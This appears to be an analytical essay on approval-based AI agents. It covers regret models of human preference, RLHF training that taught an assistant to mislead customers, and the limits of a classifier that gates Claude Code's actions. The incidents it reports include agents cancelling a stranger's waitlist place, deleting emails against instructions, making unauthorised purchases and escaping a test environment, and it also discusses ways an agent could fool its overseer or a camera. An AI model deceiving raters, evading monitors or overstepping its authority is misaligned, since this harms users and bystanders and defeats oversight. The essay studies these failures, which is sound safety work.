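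### Judgements that already look ahead

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, use a similar idea to explain how people choose between two short pieces of behaviour. They assume that people prefer the piece with less regret, which is the future reward lost through bad decisions. The usual assumption is that people prefer the piece that collects more reward.

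Suppose every step has a reward of −1. One agent takes two steps towards its goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model, which compares summed reward, predicts that people will be evenly divided. But the second agent's detour wastes four steps, two away from the goal and two back. The regret model takes this into account and predicts that people will prefer the first agent about 98% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox's earlier work, found that regret described real people's preferences better than summed reward did.

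If people judge in this way, their ratings suit approval-based training very well. A step's rating already accounts for where the step leads, so the agent only has to take the best-rated step, without adding up later ratings. Knox and colleagues call this the simpler and more appropriate use of such judgements.

They also prove a result that clarifies the dispute between Ngo and Shah. A perfect step has a regret of 0 and every other step is worse, so the best available rating in any situation is 0. Ngo's formula for turning approval into an equivalent reward subtracts the best rating in the next situation, which is now 0. Approval and reward are then the same, and a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one do equally well.

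This changes when the ratings contain errors. Suppose the owner rates every step 0.3 too high, so that painting the next car gets 0.3 instead of 0, and moving the ladders gets 0.1 instead of −0.2. An agent that takes the best-rated step paints the car, but one that adds up its ratings can keep gaining 0.1 by moving the ladders. If it learned the ratings from comparisons between sequences with the same number of steps, it couldn't detect the error, because the extra 0.3 per step raises both totals equally.

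Knox and colleagues found that the harm from such errors depends on how much reward an agent can collect by looping back to where it started. Earlier researchers had seen real agents fall into these loops when trained to accumulate human feedback as reward. These findings support Shah's claim that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in an ordinary reward, but only if training doesn't add the ratings together.

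The simulated raters in these experiments followed the regret model exactly, while real people have to guess how well things could still go after each step. An owner who doesn't know what a spray gun can do won't notice what is lost by leaving it in its box.

Knox and colleagues also point out that the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences treats each reply as if nothing followed it, even in a long conversation. This makes the training short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the raters, much as in MONA. The mistakes that chatbots learn from their raters are therefore relevant to act-based agents.

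### Ratings of what looks good

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on human feedback made people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the problem arises because raters have to predict the future. Their shopping assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only part of this information and had to ask about the rest. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution can't tell whether the assistant is lying about the resolution. If a television with 8K is worth 1 to her and one without it is worth −1, and the assistant convinces her that there is a 95% chance of 8K, she expects the purchase to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but she gets −1 if the television doesn't have it.

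An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to make such claims. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the value customers got from their purchases fell and eventually became negative.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to simulate what happens after the conversation. The simulated customer makes a decision, learns something about the result and only then rates the assistant. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't change a television's simulated features by what it says, so it gains nothing by exaggerating them.

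A language model played the customers and raters during training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value to the customer (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
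| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how hard this problem is to see from ratings alone, since people were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with responses written in advance. Its customers also had no independent way to check a claim, whereas a garage owner can sometimes read the label on the tin.

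### Foresight or hindsight

These results are a problem for methods in which an overseer approves a step without seeing its outcome. Flattery takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. Showing the overseer the outcome helps reduce flattery, but it also gives the agent a reason to arrange what she will see. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, multi-step hacking returned.

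Suppose the garage owner has three plans to choose from and can rate them either in advance or after seeing the result. These numbers are invented:

| Plan | True value | Rating in advance | Rating after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use good paint | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Use cheap paint and call it weatherproof | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Fit pink bulbs to fool the camera | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The agent learns to lie about the paint if the owner rates its steps in advance, and to fool the camera if she bases her ratings on the result. The better choice depends on whether the agent can more easily distort her predictions or her observations. Uesato and colleagues reached a similar view in 2022. They recommended outcome feedback where people can measure success reliably and completely, and step feedback elsewhere.

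Hindsight worked well for the shopping assistant because the assistant only gave advice. It could influence what the customer bought, but not the television itself or how the customer found out about its resolution. The simulation also measured what the customer wanted, whereas the reward in the loan task was itself flawed. An agent that acts in the world has more ways to affect what its overseer later sees. For example, a simulation that leaves out the agent's claims about the paint must still include the bulbs the agent has fitted.

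The owner could give each plan both ratings and keep the lower one. The three plans would then get 6, 2 and 1, and the agent would use good paint. But a plan that fools both her and the camera would still succeed. If the agent told her that pink light helps paint dry, and this raised her advance rating of the bulbs to 8, the lower of the bulbs' two ratings would also be 8.

She could also use results to improve her judgement without changing her past ratings. If the cheap paint washes off in the rain, the agent keeps its high rating for that job, but she will trust its next claim about paint less. This protects against flattery only if the truth eventually comes out, and an owner who only looks at the camera's count will learn to approve of the bulbs.

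## Evidence from agents in use

Companies now sell agents that write software, sort email and make bookings. OpenAI and Anthropic make the models behind many of these agents, and each publishes a document on how its models should behave. Some of OpenAI's guidance is close to Christiano's rule.

### Written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example similar to the pink cars, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. The Spec says that, to avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about them where appropriate. It should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email.

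OpenAI's guidance on side effects, summarised in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that the model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and avoid bad surprises. It should balance these aims against finishing the job quickly and well. The guidance gives no formula, so the model has to judge each case, much as Christiano wanted side effects to be considered when judging a step. But OpenAI wrote the considerations down, as Yudkowsky did, instead of leaving the model to learn them all from ratings.

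OpenAI wrote down defaults for a practical reason. It grants that a model could in theory derive some of the right behaviour from broad principles, but in practice the model can't easily do this on the fly, and people find the results harder to predict. If a garage owner's agent infers everything, she can't be sure whether it will ask before buying a $400 compressor. A written rule lets her predict this, even if the rule is sometimes silly.

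OpenAI also differs from Christiano on whose approval counts. Its models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then its other system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then the user's instructions. A user therefore doesn't get bomb-making advice even if they would approve of it. The two are closer on goals, since OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue it autonomously.

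Anthropic uses a constitution in training its Claude models. It explains its reasons at length there because it thinks this makes the model more likely to develop good values, and it warns that Claude's outputs may not always reflect those values.

These documents describe what the companies want, which is not always what their models do. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind the document, can't cover every situation, and can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Developers commonly train such models on outcomes too, so the same model can learn from one part of its training to respect limits and from another that getting past an obstacle leads to reward.

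### Permission prompts

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Accepting one of these prompts is approval in the strict sense, because the user judges the step before seeing its result. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and that people who see many prompts tend to stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of 97%.

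Careful users could also have an acceptance rate that high. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of all commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers some coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

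The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew that the vendor was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The low refusal rate after many prompts is the more worrying result for anyone who wants a person to rate every step.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. This supports showing the garage owner the whole paint bill before the first purchase.

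Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### A model in place of the approver

Anthropic handed most of the approving to another model. In Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, a classifier labels the riskier actions "allow" or "block" before Claude Code carries them out. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the user's goal. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction to fix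 it.

The classifier resembles Christiano's overseer, because it predicts a person's view of a step without seeing the result. But it can only block steps. Claude's training determines which action it chooses, and the classifier doesn't compare that action with the alternatives, so a poor but harmless step gets through as easily as an excellent one.

Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides the results of earlier actions, mainly to keep out malicious instructions from web pages and files. When the engineers included both, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had gone too far. This is some evidence for the worry, raised about MONA, that an agent allowed to explain its steps will mislead its overseer. When the engineers also hid the user's messages, the classifier let the fewest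 dangerous actions through, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic's own tests, and an independent one described in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced very different error rates:

| Test of auto mode | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
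| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | – |
| Independent test, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Independent test, the 160 actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The classifier did far better than people on the commands from the paid study. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little.

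The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a command that overwrites the code's history. A garage agent would make the same mistake if it classed repainting a customer's car as serious but treated "all the cars" as permission.

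After a block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the human is brought back in. If an agent ignored the instruction and tried three harmful routes, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts would probably be similar to each other, and so more likely to all fail, but repeated attempts can still raise the chance that a harmful step gets through. It therefore matters whether an agent searches for steps that its overseer will let through.

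The independent test used 128 requests in which the user's purpose was clear but the limits were not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests covered cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files, and varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. The branch and job requests closely match cases that Anthropic designed auto mode to block.

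Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was no sign that an action was unauthorised. The other 93 actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without this check because the user can review the edits later. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes the high overall rate of wrongly allowed actions to these edits in particular. By subtraction, they and any other unchecked actions account for 51 of the 115 actions wrongly allowed.

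The 17% and 81% figures both come from selected cases, so neither is an error rate for ordinary work. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they were bad enough for somebody to notice. The independent test used only requests written to be unclear. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with people checking, and reasonable people might disagree with some of the labels. Still, the two results are consistent. The classifier seems good at recognising commands that almost nobody would want, but poor at working out how far a vague request extends, which is the ability an act-based agent needs most.

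Anthropic has since reported improvements to the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with invented examples of misbehaviour, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The classifier now also gets more information about the setting, such as whether code would go to a public destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. This should help it judge whether the user consented to an action, as well as whether the action is dangerous, since the same words can authorise a harmless action in one project and a destructive one in another.

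Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule gives the classifier less flexibility to judge each request by what the user meant, but it still applies when the classifier misreads the user's intent.

Anthropic then compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and the systems may not flag both kinds of session equally often. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, the harmful flagged sessions would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions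 and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### The gym waitlist

News reports in August 2026 described an everyday case similar to the example of the customer's car. Andrew Bird, who lives in Melbourne, asked an AI agent to book him into a popular gym class. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks for a user, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent booked the class and found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed.

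Bird was fourth on another waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place as a test, and that Bird was now third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The gym's software checked users' identities when they booked a class or joined a waitlist, but not when they cancelled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent said it should have been more careful and promised not to touch anyone else's place. At Bird's request, it then wrote to the software company about the flaw.

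The outlets present this as a real event. It is plausible, but it rests on Bird's own account, and nobody has independently confirmed it. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, dates the event to April and says Bird had deleted his blog post about it and declined to be interviewed. The software company told ABC, the Australian broadcaster that first reported the story, that it doesn't discuss specific security matters. ASD (2026), a notice about the case from the Australian Signals Directorate, is based on ABC's report. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry lists the event with the word "reportedly".

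Suppose Bird would have rated cancelling a stranger's place at 1 if he didn't mind and 0 if he did, and would have rated a message explaining the flaw and asking what to do at 0.8 either way. An act-based agent would then cancel the place only if it was more than 80% sure that he wouldn't mind. Few people who ask about moving up a waitlist want a stranger removed from it, and Bird said he had no intention of doing this. He had only asked whether it was possible. Anthropic's rules for auto mode would count that as a question, but those rules apply to Claude Code, not OpenClaw.

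The rule can be hard to apply because a user's approval may depend on how a step is described. The agent called the cancellation a test. A careful user might approve of "check whether the system verifies who is cancelling" but probably not "remove the first person from the waitlist", and here they were the same step. An overseer who rates a description of a step can be misled even if nobody is trying to deceive her. For a similar reason, Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the real effect of a command, however the agent words it.

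The agent didn't behave as if its only goal was to improve Bird's place in the queue either. It removed one of the three people ahead of him, reported it at once and apologised when he objected. An agent with only that goal would have removed all three and had no reason to admit it. The agent may have known quite a lot about what users approve of but not used that knowledge before acting, just as language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. The apology is weak evidence of this because Bird had already made his view clear.

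The Next Web reports that the cancellation happened before Bird asked about the waitlist, while SigmaLive reports that it happened after. The order affects how much Bird is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had explicitly asked to move to first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to do so. But if the agent had already removed the stranger by then, Bird's question can't have caused the cancellation.

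Christiano's rule would have protected the person who lost the place only because Bird, the user, would disapprove of cancelling it. A more selfish user might have approved, and an agent that predicted this correctly would have cancelled the place. OpenAI's chain of command offers some protection in such cases, because its highest rules apply whatever the user wants. ASD suggests having a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially where they may affect other users. Given how people respond to permission prompts, this review is more likely to work if the agent asks rarely.

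Graham Barlow, in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, responded by adding a sentence to all his instructions. Under it, the agent may use only options available to an ordinary user, must not change other people's bookings, and must ask before doing anything irreversible. This will probably help, since stating the limits eliminated Claude Code's unauthorised actions in the benchmark of overeager coding agents. But he added the rule about bookings only after reading about the gym, and it doesn't help someone whose agent is handling their tax return. The rule about ordinary options covers far more cases, but the agent has to work out what an ordinary user could do.

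### Asked to look, not to act

In the gym case, the agent had to infer what Bird wouldn't want. Sometimes the user says what they don't want and the agent does it anyway. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. An agent wouldn't need a subtle model of the user to get this right.

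ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026) reports a similar case. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest which emails to delete or archive, and it started deleting them. Better inference about unstated wishes wouldn't have helped her, because she had already told the agent to suggest deletions rather than make them.

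In Luitel's example, the purchase goes through because the user gave the agent access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid permission to buy, but not the user's instruction today not to buy anything. Afterwards, the shop has a record of the order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction, but nothing links the three. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a short list of limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and show it to the user for approval. The shop would then check every attempted purchase against the list.

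This kind of check is outside the agent's control, so it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. The user also has to approve only one short list instead of dozens of steps. But the check enforces only what is on the list. If the user wants a shirt and the agent buys one for $29 that the user finds ugly, every check passes. A person or program also has to translate the user's request into limits, which again requires inferring what the user meant. Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words so that investigators can find translation errors later.

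### Causes and frequency

Some bad outcomes come from errors in execution rather than from wrong predictions about what the user would approve of. OpenAI distinguishes a model that misunderstands its task from one that understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (February 2026) reported that an agent with access to a software engineer's iMessage account had sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Almost no model of a user would predict approval for that, so a software fault seems at least as likely as a wrong prediction about his wishes.

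Developers have reported much larger failures to stay within scope. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios attributes both this and the gym case to a "programmed instinct" to keep looking for a way past a barrier.

That may be right, but the gym reports don't establish it. Training on outcomes could have taught the model to keep trying things until something worked. The model could also have picked up the habits of security testers from its training text, which would fit its talk of testing and its tidy account of the flaw. Or it could have guessed wrongly about Bird. OpenClaw's instructions to the model may also have contributed. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same task to models that differ only in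 their training, as Farquhar and colleagues did with MONA, and a customer's past gym booking doesn't allow that comparison.

News reports also can't show how often agents overstep, because an agent that books a class without incident doesn't make the news. Anthropic's 52 cases show how many known bad actions the classifier misses, but not how often Claude attempts such actions. The Next Web cites a count of 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs at Britain's AI Security Institute. That gives a rate for the tests, but the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

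Counts of blocked actions are also hard to interpret. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. If Gusto's sessions are typically about that long, mistaken blocks alone could explain the 10%.
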